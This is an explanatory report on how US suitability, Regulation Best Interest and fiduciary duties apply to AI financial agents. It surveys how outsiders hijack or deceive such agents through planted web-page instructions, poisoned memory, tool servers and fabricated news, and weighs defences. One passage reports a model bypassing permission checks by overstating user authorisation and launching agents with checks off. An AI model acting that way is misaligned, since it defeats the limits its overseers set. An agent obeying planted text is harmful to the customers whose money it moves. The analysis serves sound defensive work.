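# Fiduciary duty for AI financial agents that outsiders can manipulate

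## What do financial advisers owe their clients, and what changes when the adviser is an AI agent?

Firms that advise the public on investments owe their customers legal duties, because many customers cannot judge the advice and bear the loss when it is bad. In the United States, those duties depend on the kind of firm. A broker-dealer buys and sells securities for customers, often for a commission on each trade, and must have good grounds for whatever it recommends. An investment adviser sells the advice itself, often for a yearly percentage of the client's assets, and owes the client a fiduciary duty, which means it must serve the client's interest for as long as the relationship lasts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, enforces both sets of duties. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory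 body, writes further rules for broker-dealers.

Some of this advice now comes from AI financial agents, which are systems built on a language model that advise customers or act on their accounts through software tools. These agents read a lot of text that neither the customer nor the firm wrote, including web pages, messages and the output of other programs. An outsider who writes some of that text can sometimes change what an agent recommends or buys. Lawmakers and judges wrote the existing duties with human advisers in mind, and it is not obvious how those duties apply when an outsider has manipulated the adviser.

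Suppose a retired woman of 70 has $200,000 in savings, draws on it for living costs and could not easily absorb a large loss. Someone recommends that she put the money into a fund that charges 2 per cent a year, or $4,000, although another fund with much the same holdings charges 0.2 per cent, or $400. Three standards might govern that recommendation, and each requires something different of the person making it.

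### Suitability

The least strict standard requires that a recommendation fit the customer's finances, goals and risk tolerance. Under FINRA's Rule 2111 (*Suitability*), a broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer. The broker must also use reasonable diligence to learn the customer's age, other investments, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance.

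The rule has three parts. Reasonable-basis suitability means that a broker who recommends the fund must understand its risks and rewards well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors. Customer-specific suitability concerns whether the fund suits this particular retiree. Quantitative suitability concerns the number of trades. If the broker moved her from fund to fund every few months, each purchase might be defensible alone, but together they could run up costs that made no sense for her.

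So the broker would have to know what the 2 per cent fund holds, and have reason to think she can bear the risk and will not need the money too soon. The fee matters less, because FINRA's account of reasonable diligence mentions risks and rewards but not costs. On a plain reading, a broker could satisfy it without looking at the cheaper fund.

Brokers cannot disclaim the duty, but it applies only when they make a recommendation. A broker can explain diversification or estimate the income a customer will need in retirement without triggering the rule, as long as the broker recommends no particular security. FINRA says only that whether something is a "recommendation" depends on the facts and circumstances, so there is much room to dispute when software that chats with customers has made one.

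In practice, Rule 2111 would no longer cover the retiree. Since June 2020 it has not applied to recommendations that fall under the SEC's newer rule for retail customers, so it now governs recommendations to everyone else, such as institutions. The newer rule contains stronger versions of Rule 2111's three parts.

### Regulation Best Interest

That newer rule is Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), which the SEC adopted in 2019. It protects people who receive a broker-dealer's recommendation and use it mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation best interest* requires the broker to act in the customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made" and not to put its own financial or other interest ahead of the customer's. A broker satisfies this duty by meeting four obligations: disclosure, care, conflict of interest and compliance.

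Disclosure means that the broker must tell the retiree in writing, before or when making the recommendation, that the broker is acting as a broker, what fees and costs she will pay, and what limits apply to the products on offer. The broker must also disclose every material fact about conflicts of interest, including whether the fund's manager pays the brokerage for each sale.

The care obligation follows the three parts of suitability but sets a higher standard. The broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that the fund is in the client's best interest. The broker must now also understand and weigh costs along with risks and rewards, so a tenfold difference in fees between two similar funds needs an explanation.

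The other two obligations fall on the firm. Under the first, it must enforce written policies that identify conflicts and disclose or eliminate them, and that reduce any incentive for individual brokers to favour themselves or the firm. It must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward selling particular securities within a limited period. Under the second, it needs policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the whole regulation.

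Reg BI applies when the broker makes the recommendation and doesn't require the broker to monitor the investment afterward, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. If the fund doubled its fee a year later, the broker would not have to call her. But if the broker has agreed to monitor the account, silence can amount to an implicit recommendation to keep the fund, which Reg BI covers, according to SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association.

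### Fiduciary duty

Investment advisers owe their clients more, and usually for longer. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does not define a fiduciary duty, but courts have inferred one from section 206, which prohibits fraud by advisers, including any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). Capital Gains mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, without its subscribers' knowledge, the firm bought shares, recommended them in the report as a long-term investment, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose a few days later. This is known as scalping. The SEC asked for an order requiring disclosure, but the lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to injure its clients or that any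 client had lost money.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Arthur Goldberg wrote that Congress had meant to eliminate, or at least expose, every conflict of interest that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that was not disinterested. Clients were entitled to know whether their adviser was serving "two masters". The firm could not defend itself by showing that it honestly thought its tips were sound.

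The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the fullest official account of the duty today. It covers advisers registered with the SEC, advisers registered with a state and those exempt from registration. SEC-registered advisers had about 41 million client accounts at the end of 2018. The duty begins when a prospective client becomes a client, for instance by opening an account. Until then, the Act's antifraud provisions protect her. Once she becomes a client, any earlier advice about what type of account to open must also meet the fiduciary standard. Adviser and client may agree on a narrow service, but they cannot waive the duty by contract.

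According to the same document, the SEC must prove scienter, roughly an intent to deceive, to establish a violation of section 206(1), but only simple negligence for section 206(2). In *Robare Group v. SEC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington again held that negligence is enough under section 206(2). Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable adviser would have taken, so an adviser can violate the Act even with good intentions toward its clients.

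The fiduciary duty has two parts. Under the duty of care, the retiree's adviser must ask about her finances, experience and goals, and generally update this information if the relationship continues. The adviser must investigate the fund well enough not to base its advice on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". It must also reasonably believe that the fund serves her best interest, given the portfolio the adviser manages for her.

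The SEC treats cost as one factor among many, alongside liquidity, volatility and how expensive it is to exit, so a high fee does not by itself rule out a fund. An adviser who picked the cheapest fund without further analysis would also fall short of the duty. But the adviser needs a reason to think the more expensive fund is worth an extra $3,600 a year to the client, and it is hard to see what that reason would be when the two funds hold much the same investments.

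An adviser's duty of care can continue after the client buys an investment. An adviser who charges a percentage of the client's assets every year has a relatively extensive duty to monitor the account, while one who drew up a single financial plan for a one-off fee probably has none. An adviser who also chooses the broker for the client's trades must seek "best execution", meaning the most favourable overall terms in the circumstances.

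The duty of loyalty forbids the adviser to put its own interest ahead of the client's. If the adviser recommends a fund whose manager pays it, it must either give up the payment or describe it specifically enough for the client to understand it and consent. Saying that it "may" receive such payments is inadequate when it already does. After disclosing the payment, the adviser must still believe that the fund is in the client's best interest.

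### From questionnaires to agents

Automated advice is older than language models. A robo-adviser typically gives the customer a questionnaire and uses fixed rules to turn the answers into a portfolio. The SEC stated in 2019 that robo-advisers owe the same fiduciary duty as any other registered adviser, and it has brought cases against several of them.

The retiree's ten answers might produce a portfolio of 30 per cent shares and 70 per cent bonds. Anyone else who gave the same answers would get the same portfolio, and a compliance officer could test the combinations before launch to look for bad results. A stranger has little opportunity to feed information into such a system, except by moving market prices.

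By 2020, some automated advisers had moved beyond fixed rules. In that year's *Investment Advisers’ Fiduciary Duties*, the lawyers Caiazza, Rosenblum and Sartain compared conventional algorithms with systems that derive their own rules from data. They warned that software which infers a client's preferences from her behaviour, instead of asking her, could act against her stated wishes. They recommended testing before launch and periodically afterwards, and they held the adviser responsible for every decision its AI makes. They also advised firms to watch for cybersecurity threats, but they were mostly concerned with systems that misjudge the client or perform badly.

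An agent built on a language model works differently again. Suppose the retiree asks one to find a fund that pays more than her savings account and to move $50,000 into it. The model receives her request together with standing instructions from the deployer, the firm that offers the agent to customers. It writes a search query, and the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The software may then add a fund brochure, a newspaper article and a page from a discussion forum. The model uses all of this to produce a next step, which might be another search, an answer to her, or an order to buy. Many agents also store notes between sessions, so a false claim picked up in March can affect the advice an agent gives in June.

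The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard that lets AI systems connect to outside data and services without a custom-built link to each one. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a service is offered through an MCP server and an AI application connects to that server as a client. A brokerage could therefore run an MCP server that lets a customer's agent read balances or place orders.

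Compliance officers can't test the inputs to such an agent in advance, because the inputs can be anything people have written. The model also receives the retiree's request, the deployer's instructions and a stranger's web page as text. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this by placing text where the model will read it and treat it as an instruction.

Theodore Edwards, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, wrote in Law360's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* (2026) that AI has not yet changed advisers' obligations and may alter only how firms meet them. In Edwards's account, a firm must understand its model well enough to explain to a layperson how it works and why it suits the task. The firm also needs a reasonable basis for relying on the output, which for investment decisions may involve backtesting against past data, stress tests or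 a trial in a sandbox isolated from live operations. It should then monitor performance, investigate anomalous results and retire tools that stop working as expected.

This is sensible advice, though the old duties fit an agent less neatly than it implies. People used to investigate a fund before they gave advice about it. With an agent, the model does part of the investigation by reading pages, and those pages can manipulate it. Monitoring has a similar drawback. An agent can check an account every hour at little cost, which looks like better care than any human adviser could offer, but each check that involves new reading exposes the agent to more text from strangers. An agent with authority to trade may also complete a purchase before the customer has seen the recommendation, leaving her no chance to refuse it.

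### A disloyal motive from outside

Motive raises a harder problem. The duties of care and loyalty address two familiar reasons advisers fail their clients, carelessness and self-interest. Capital Gains, for example, wanted trading profits. In the Law360 article, Edwards expects AI to create the same kind of conflict, such as when a model optimises for the adviser's revenue or favours particular trading partners.

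Suppose the owner of a thinly traded stock hides a sentence in a web page, and the retiree's agent reads it and buys her the stock. The purchase benefits the owner at the retiree's expense, as disloyal advice would. But the firm that runs the agent gains nothing from the scheme, has never heard of the stock's owner and would have stopped the trade if it had known about the scheme.

The closest precedent that the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in 1963 was *Ridgely v. Keene*, a New York case of 1909. The publisher of an advisory service had agreed, for pay, to influence his clients to buy a certain stock, and he did not tell them. He said he honestly believed they would profit, but the court called his belief "wholly immaterial" and his conduct "a palpable fraud". As with a manipulated AI agent, the motive came from outside the adviser's business. But the publisher had taken the money and knew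 what he was hiding, whereas a manipulated agent can steer clients in the same way even if no one at the firm has made a deal.

The wording of the rules leaves some room for argument. Reg BI defines a conflict as "an interest that might incline a broker" to make a recommendation that is not disinterested, without specifying whose interest. Its central prohibition, however, covers only the interests of the broker and its staff. In a footnote about how advisers share out investment opportunities, the SEC quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. The Restatement bars anyone who acts for another from using the position "to benefit the agent or a third party". The owner of the stock could be that third party, but "using" a position suggests a choice, and the firm did not choose to benefit the owner.

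The usual remedies for a conflict of interest do not work well here either. An adviser must remove the conflict, or disclose it and obtain consent, but a firm can do neither if it does not know the conflict exists. The SEC lets an adviser disclose that it "may" have a conflict when the conflict has not yet arisen but reasonably might, so a firm could perhaps warn customers that outsiders may influence its agent. The retiree would still have no way to tell which recommendation to distrust.

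The duty of care applies more directly. The SEC generally allows an adviser to rely on what a client reports about her own finances, and does not fault the adviser if the client misled it. The SEC gives no such protection to an adviser who relies on what strangers write about an investment; that adviser must investigate. The legal question about the planted sentence is then whether the firm took reasonable care over what its agent read and what it allowed the agent to do. Negligence would be enough to violate section 206(2), but a successful attack does not by itself prove negligence. Much depends on what a careful firm could have done to prevent it.

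## How can outsiders steer an AI financial agent, and how well do defences work?

An outsider can make an AI financial agent act against its customer's interests by hijacking it or deceiving it. A hijacked agent follows the outsider's instructions, while a deceived agent still follows the customer's instructions but acts on false information.

The owner of the thinly traded stock hijacked the retiree's agent by hiding an instruction in a web page, which the agent obeyed. If the owner had instead published a false report that a large company was about to buy the business, that would have been deception, and the agent might have done what the retiree would have wanted if the report had been true. A rough way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the trade would have made sense for her if everything the agent read had been accurate.

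The law may treat an agent that relies on false information differently from one that follows instructions planted in a web page. Human advisers sometimes fall for false press releases, and the duty of care already requires them to make a reasonable inquiry. But human advisers do not take orders from web pages, so a firm whose agent does so looks more like an adviser who failed to secure the office than one who misjudged the evidence.

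Model developers mostly publish figures on hijacking, but a model that resists hijacking can still be easy to deceive.

### Instructions in the text an agent reads

Prompt injection is the usual way to hijack an agent. In direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override its standing instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in material the agent fetches, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. Outsiders nearly always use indirect injection because they cannot type into the customer's chat window.

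A customer may see nothing wrong with a web page that manipulates her AI agent. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, sort attacks on financial AI into seventeen types, one of which uses invisible characters and letters that look like other letters. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe an experiment in which Rizvani and colleagues used such tricks to alter a single day of headlines. Nine language models read the altered headlines to judge the mood of the news for a trading system, and the system's annual return fell by as much as 17.7 percentage points.

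In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, an early public test of indirect injection. It had 97 tasks, set in an office, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank, and 629 test cases that combined a task with a planted instruction. In the banking tasks, an agent might have to pay a bill when the bill or the description of an incoming payment contained an instruction to send money to the attacker. Attacks succeeded less than 25 per cent of the time against the best agents, but this is only partly reassuring, because the agents of 2024 also failed about a third of the tasks when nobody attacked them.

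Models have improved since. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 per cent robust to direct attacks and 97.13 per cent robust to indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the tests are comparable, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter, to 2.87 per cent. About one indirect attack in 35 still succeeds, and the indirect rate is the one that matters for an agent that reads strangers' web pages.

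An agent's vulnerability to manipulation can depend as much on its setting as on its model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts to manipulate it in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, which publishes the model's test results. An agent that trades by clicking through a brokerage's website is closer to the second case.

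Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to that date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. It also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An outsider might be able to exploit this by planting text saying the customer has given permission.

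A determined attacker may succeed even if attacks rarely work in a developer's own tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which no other benchmark had breached as far as the company knew. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to show that attacks work, but the developers have the opposite incentive.

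### Stored memory

An outsider who alters an agent's memory can influence a trade weeks later. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a paper by researchers at Princeton University, showed how with ElizaOS, a framework for agents that make cryptocurrency transactions under rules a user sets. ElizaOS stores successful transactions and adds them to the model's input each time it runs. The researchers planted text through the chat service Discord and formatted it like the agent's own records, so the agent could mistake an attacker's request for something it had properly done before. ElizaOS's plug-ins share one memory, so text planted on Discord could harm a different user on X.

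Attackers can also reach an agent through email. Personal agents such as OpenClaw process outside messages even while running in the background, and they decide for themselves what to store. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) counts such an attack as successful only if the agent stores the falsehood without the user noticing, and the falsehood survives into later sessions and changes the agent's behaviour as the attacker intended. This is a stricter standard than for an ordinary hijacking, which needs only one bad action to succeed.

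A planted memory can be a false fact about a company or a false rule about what the customer wants, so it may lead to either deception or hijacking. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which examines academic trading systems, warns of planted memories that survive resets and retraining. The email that caused a trade may be months old when the agent makes it, so a firm that checks only what the agent read that day would not find it.

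### Tools and data feeds

Agents depend on other software to get prices, check account balances and execute orders. Someone who controls one of these services can deceive the agent by returning a false price, or possibly hijack it by including an instruction in a reply. MCP puts more people in a position to do this, because it lets agents call tools that third parties publish. Robinhood, for one, now lets customers connect outside agents to their accounts through MCP.

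*TradeTrap* (2025) maps where an attacker could interfere with a trading agent, from its data sources and prompts to its memory and order placement. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these attacks assume access to tool servers and internal interfaces. Normally only an insider, a supplier or a successful intruder would have that access.

Na and colleagues measured how much inside access helps an attacker. They used a system of agents, all built on GPT-4.1, in which analysts read the news, researchers argued for and against buying, traders made proposals and a risk manager made the final decision. The system traded Bitcoin and four large US stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. An attack succeeded if the system made the attacker's chosen decision on a day when it would otherwise have decided something else.

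An attacker who could add text to the risk manager's input succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time. Replacing the trader's objective worked at most 18 per cent of the time, possibly because an uncompromised risk manager rejected the resulting proposals. The risk manager in this design was both the safety check and the final decision-maker, so once an attacker had compromised it, no later check could catch the error.

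### False but ordinary-looking news

Most outsiders have no such access, but they can post on social media, where a false story may work better than a command.

Wang and Saxena tested whether fabricated information could steer a simple trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In each run, the agent received market data and news about one of 15 US stocks and had to buy, sell or hold. The researchers added one fabricated item and counted the attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. In 150 control runs without a fabricated item, the decision never changed.

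Fabricated information changed the agent's decision in 62 per cent of 3,750 runs. Planted instructions changed it in 14 per cent of 3,000 runs, or 16 per cent excluding instructions that targeted tools the agent did not have. The agent had a trading policy to follow, and commands to abandon it mostly failed, but false news gave the agent a reason to trade under that policy. Two short false reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every run.

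The agent seems to have responded more to the style of a credible report than to its content. When the researchers removed either the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, although the claim was the same. They tried each edit on only one stock, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. A false report worked just as well when mixed with 240 ordinary headlines. The agent did check which company a story was about, and a report that named a different company worked only 7 per cent of the time.

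An attacker could also choose the direction of the trade. When the fabricated story imitated a specific event, such as a takeover or a regulator's decision, 87 per cent of successful attacks produced the exact action the attacker wanted. Vague stories about market mood did little better than chance.

An attack's success depended heavily on what the agent already planned to do. A panel of fake technical indicators changed the decision 91 per cent of the time when the agent was about to hold, but only 12 per cent when it was about to buy. In the buy cases, real indicators in the agent's input already supported a purchase, and the fake ones could not easily outweigh them.

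The experiment put the agent at a disadvantage in some respects, because the agent could not look anything up and no genuine report contradicted the false one. An agent that searched for confirmation might have done better, unless it found the same falsehood repeated elsewhere.

The gap between false news and injected commands may not hold for other systems either. Na and colleagues altered a tenth of the news articles that their agents read and got the decision they wanted about 20 per cent of the time. Injecting commands into a tenth of the social media posts worked 24 to 30 per cent of the time, but the difference between the two attacks was not statistically significant. Their study used a different model from the earlier experiment, a stricter definition of success, and several agents that could catch a mistake. Both experiments show that false news can manipulate trading agents, but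 they don't establish whether it works better than injected commands.

A manipulated trade can also make money. Wang and Saxena gave simulated agents $10,000, let them borrow another $10,000, and fed them false news for two months. Agents pressured to buy ended up $1,309 richer on average than agents left alone, mostly because one stock rose sharply, but their largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper. Agents pressured to sell ended up $309 poorer. The retiree cannot easily absorb a large loss, so an outsider who adds risk to her account wrongs her even if the market rises.

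### Persuasion by a seller or a seller's agent

A seller has an open and legitimate reason to talk to the customer's agent, and more and more sellers may use agents of their own. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated such a market. Agents acting for consumers looked for a restaurant or a contractor, and agents acting for businesses answered questions and made offers. Some businesses' descriptions included fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or planted instructions.

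Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it, although a forceful injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, injections often sent every payment to the manipulative business, and fake credentials and reviews also won it extra sales. The forceful injection combined a command with false warnings about competitors, so it was both hijacking and deception, and real attackers have no reason to keep the two separate.

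The researchers also found that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never choosing the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its product. Wang and Saxena cite a related finding that agents that set prices made different decisions when the format of the numbers or the order of competitors changed, even though the figures stayed the same.

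These were restaurants and contractors, and newer models may compare offers more carefully. But if an agent choosing a fund for the retiree's $50,000 behaved the same way, she could end up in the 2 per cent fund because its seller replied first. Nobody would have lied to the agent or given it an order, so this would be hard to call an attack. It looks much more like an adviser failing to consider the alternatives.

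### Real incidents

Na and colleagues cite six-figure losses in deployed systems, including cases in which hostile inputs led an agent to transfer funds to an attacker. They also cite a loss of similar size caused by an agent's unguarded action, without an outsider's involvement.

Some AI financial agents control live wallets and make irreversible transactions. Stealing from them is simple because it takes only one transfer. An agent that can trade shares but cannot withdraw cash is a less convenient target, because the attacker has to profit indirectly. For example, the attacker could buy a stock first and sell it when the manipulated agents create demand for it, but that requires capital and a brokerage account.

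Attackers can also use injection to steal information. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract data without any action by the user. The same method could expose a customer's holdings or account details even if her agent couldn't trade.

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Wang and Saxena fear a repeat in which thousands of AI agents read the same false post and react alike. In their simulation, each bullish injection led an agent to commit roughly $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power, so a thousand such agents would place about $16 million in orders. This total assumes that all the agents run similar models on the same news, which nobody has shown to be true of real retail customers' agents.

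### Training the model

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. OpenAI looks for weaknesses with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained through self-play. Anthropic's results suggest that newer models are much harder to hijack. VentureBeat, citing the company's May 2026 system card, reported that in tests of web-browsing agents without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 5.9 per cent against Mythos Preview.

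Training causes the customer little inconvenience, because the agent can still read any page and use any tool. It is much less effective against deception. Wang and Saxena tested five of their strongest attacks on three OpenAI models and measured how often each model changed its decision. Two of the five attacks used false facts, so the averages count that type of attack twice.

| Model | False fact | False market mood | Fake indicators | Fake agreement between sources | Average |
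|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o rejected the fake indicators, which it could compare with the real market data in its input. Nothing in that input contradicted the report of an arrest. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, ignored the false facts about two stocks it had no position in, but acted on those about the three it already held in 33 to 100 per cent of runs. None of these models is a current frontier model, and a newer one might do better. But an agent cannot confirm by reasoning alone that an executive was arrested that morning, so it needs another source.

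The way researchers present an attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when Wang and Saxena attached the false news in a block marked as adversarial, but it did so 46 per cent of the time when the same news appeared as an ordinary headline. Real attackers do not label their attacks, so a firm that relies on a labelled test could badly overestimate its agent's resistance to manipulation.

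### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter is a separate program that inspects incoming text and blocks or flags suspected attacks before the model acts on them. In AgentDojo, one such filter cut the attack success rate to 8 per cent. Anthropic's safeguards for its browser agent reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent.

Attackers who adapt can still get past filters. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned their attacks to twelve published defences, including filters and specially trained models. The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the defences' creators had typically reported attack success rates near zero. Persistence alone can also be enough. Against the screen-operating version of Opus 4.6, attackers given 200 attempts got through 57.1 per cent of the time, even with safeguards on.

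False news is harder to filter because the text may contain nothing suspicious. A named source and an urgent tone make a false report effective, but real breaking news has both. A filter strict enough to stop the false report of an arrest would also block a real one, and the customer might then keep a stock that any careful adviser would have sold. Wang and Saxena therefore want developers to report how many attacks a filter stops at a fixed rate of false alarms, since a filter that blocks everything would otherwise look perfect.

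### Separating instructions from data

Another approach is to design the software so that the agent cannot follow instructions in outside text, however the model interprets them. Debenedetti and colleagues did this in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the customer's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads web pages and other outside text, but it has no tools and can only extract information, such as a price or a name. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can refuse to send money to an address taken from a stranger's email.

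This defence gives a stronger guarantee than training does, because a cleverly worded page cannot add a step to the plan. It made the system only modestly less useful on AgentDojo, where the protected system completed 77 per cent of the tasks and an unprotected one completed 84 per cent.

The separation works best when the agent can plan before it reads. This suits the retiree's request to pay a particular bill, but not a request to manage her savings, because then the agent's next step depends on what it finds. Even a perfect plan can fail if the information is bad. If the plan is to buy the fund with the highest yield and a web page gives a false yield, the agent will follow the plan and buy the wrong fund. An attacker who could no longer hijack such a system would presumably try to deceive it instead.

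### Narrow permissions

A deployer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and limit what the agent can do. In one defence tested in AgentDojo, the agent first chose the tools that the customer's task required and then lost access to the rest, which reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent. This could not help in the 17 per cent of test cases where the tools for the task were also enough for the attack. Trading often has this problem, because an agent can use the same tool to buy the retiree a good fund or a bad one.

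Permissions are more useful against outright theft. If the agent cannot withdraw cash or add a new payee, an instruction to do so fails however persuasive it is. Power Systems Design's *AI Agents that Automate Investments Carry Serious Security Risks* reports that the Princeton researchers who worked on ElizaOS found defences written into the prompt largely ineffective against an attacker who could corrupt stored memory, and suggested restricting agents to a small set of approved actions. A list of approved funds would also stop the purchase of the thinly traded stock, but it would rule out some good investments.

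The restriction has to be enforced outside the model. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outsider who hijacked an agent would want it to bypass checks in the same way, but for worse reasons. If a brokerage enforces the limits on its own servers, it doesn't have to rely on the agent to follow them.

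### Spending limits and trading rules

Wang and Saxena concluded that a cap on the size of each trade would reduce the damage from an attack but would not prevent it. In their experiment, about 95 per cent of successful attacks changed the action itself, such as from hold to sell, and 5 per cent changed only the number of shares.

A cap on each trade is not enough against repeated attacks. Suppose the retiree's agent may invest no more than 2 per cent of her $200,000 in a day, or $4,000. An outsider who deceived it every day could still move $80,000 in 20 trading days. Also limiting any single stock to 5 per cent of the account would limit her holding of the owner's stock to $10,000. But she also asked the agent to move $50,000 into a fund, and the daily cap would stretch that over 13 trading days unless she approved a larger purchase.

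The agent's general trading style also affects how often attacks succeed. Wang and Saxena ran the same attacks on an agent in aggressive, medium and conservative modes, and on average 70, 55 and 28 per cent succeeded, respectively. In conservative mode, every attack failed on the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, but 70 per cent still succeeded on the two it had planned to buy. A cautious policy would suit the retiree anyway, so she would give up little for the extra security, whereas a customer who wanted rapid trading would give up more.

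### A second opinion

Since a single agent cannot tell whether a report is true, a deployer might have several agents check one another. How well this works depends heavily on how the agents are arranged. In Wang and Saxena's tests, attacks succeeded 9 per cent of the time when several analyst agents reported to a central agent that made the decision, and 74 per cent of the time when the agents debated as equals. When there was no attack, the central design made the same decisions as the single agent, so it did not simply trade less. However, that comparison covered only eight stocks, and the single agent chose to trade just one of them.

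Na and colleagues are less optimistic about such arrangements. They found that majority voting helps only while the compromised agents are a minority, and that no design they tested was robust in every case. The agents may also all be reading the same false story, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

An independent source, such as a company filing or a second news service that did its own reporting, would be better evidence. Wang and Saxena recommend checking against one but did not test this. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, they found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets. They worry that a trader who takes time to check will miss the price move. That matters a lot to someone who trades on news within minutes, but a retiree choosing a fund could wait a day and lose almost nothing.

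One defence is to require a person to approve the agent's transactions. Magentic Marketplace recommends that agents assist people with high-stakes transactions instead of replacing them, although it did not measure how many bad purchases a person would catch. Approval should work best against hijacking. The retiree would probably notice if her agent proposed to put $50,000 into a company she had never heard of after she had asked for a fund.

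She is less likely to catch deception. If the agent tells her that a takeover is coming and she has no other source, she will be judging the trade on the same false report that misled the agent. Asking her about every small trade would also defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, and she might soon approve requests without reading them. A deployer could ask only about large or unusual trades, and show her where the reason for each one came from. If a takeover rumour rested on a single anonymous post, she could see that and might trust it less.

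## Does anyone owe these duties when a customer connects an agent to a brokerage account?

Suppose the retiree's agent reads the planted sentence and buys her the thinly traded stock. A court would have to find that someone owed her a duty before it could ask whether anyone had breached it. Four parties may have contributed to the trade: the brokerage that holds her account, whoever built the agent, the company that developed the underlying model, and the retiree herself. A traditional advisory firm fills most of these roles at once, but when a customer connects an agent to her account, the parties may never have dealt with one another.

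### Robinhood's agentic accounts

The US brokerage app Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026. Customers can connect an agent of their choice through MCP and let it trade, but only in a separate account that the customer funds (Robinhood, 2026). Agents could trade only shares at first, but Robinhood soon added options and planned to add cryptocurrency, according to the technology news site The Information.

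The separate account restricts what an agent can trade but not what it can read. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see the account numbers, positions, balances, order history and watchlists of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. If the retiree moved $50,000 of her $200,000 into the agentic account, a hijacked agent could trade with only the $50,000 but could leak details of the whole $200,000. One request that Robinhood suggests to customers is to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers" in the AI supply chain. Someone who owns a thinly traded stock could profit by manipulating an agent working on that request into buying it.

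Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools an agent can use, including one that simulates an order and returns warnings and another that places the order. A customer can review an order first, but if she has told her agent not to ask for approval, it can trade without her. Robinhood describes this choice as an instruction to the agent, so a hijacked agent might trade without asking even if she wants to be asked.

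Robinhood tells customers that when they use an agent, "all investment decisions are yours". It says that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents or guarantee that their output is suitable, and that the customer bears all the risk. A court may or may not enforce those terms. Robinhood's risk disclosure warns that agents can make errors, misinterpret instructions and act on outdated information, but it does not mention that outsiders could manipulate them.

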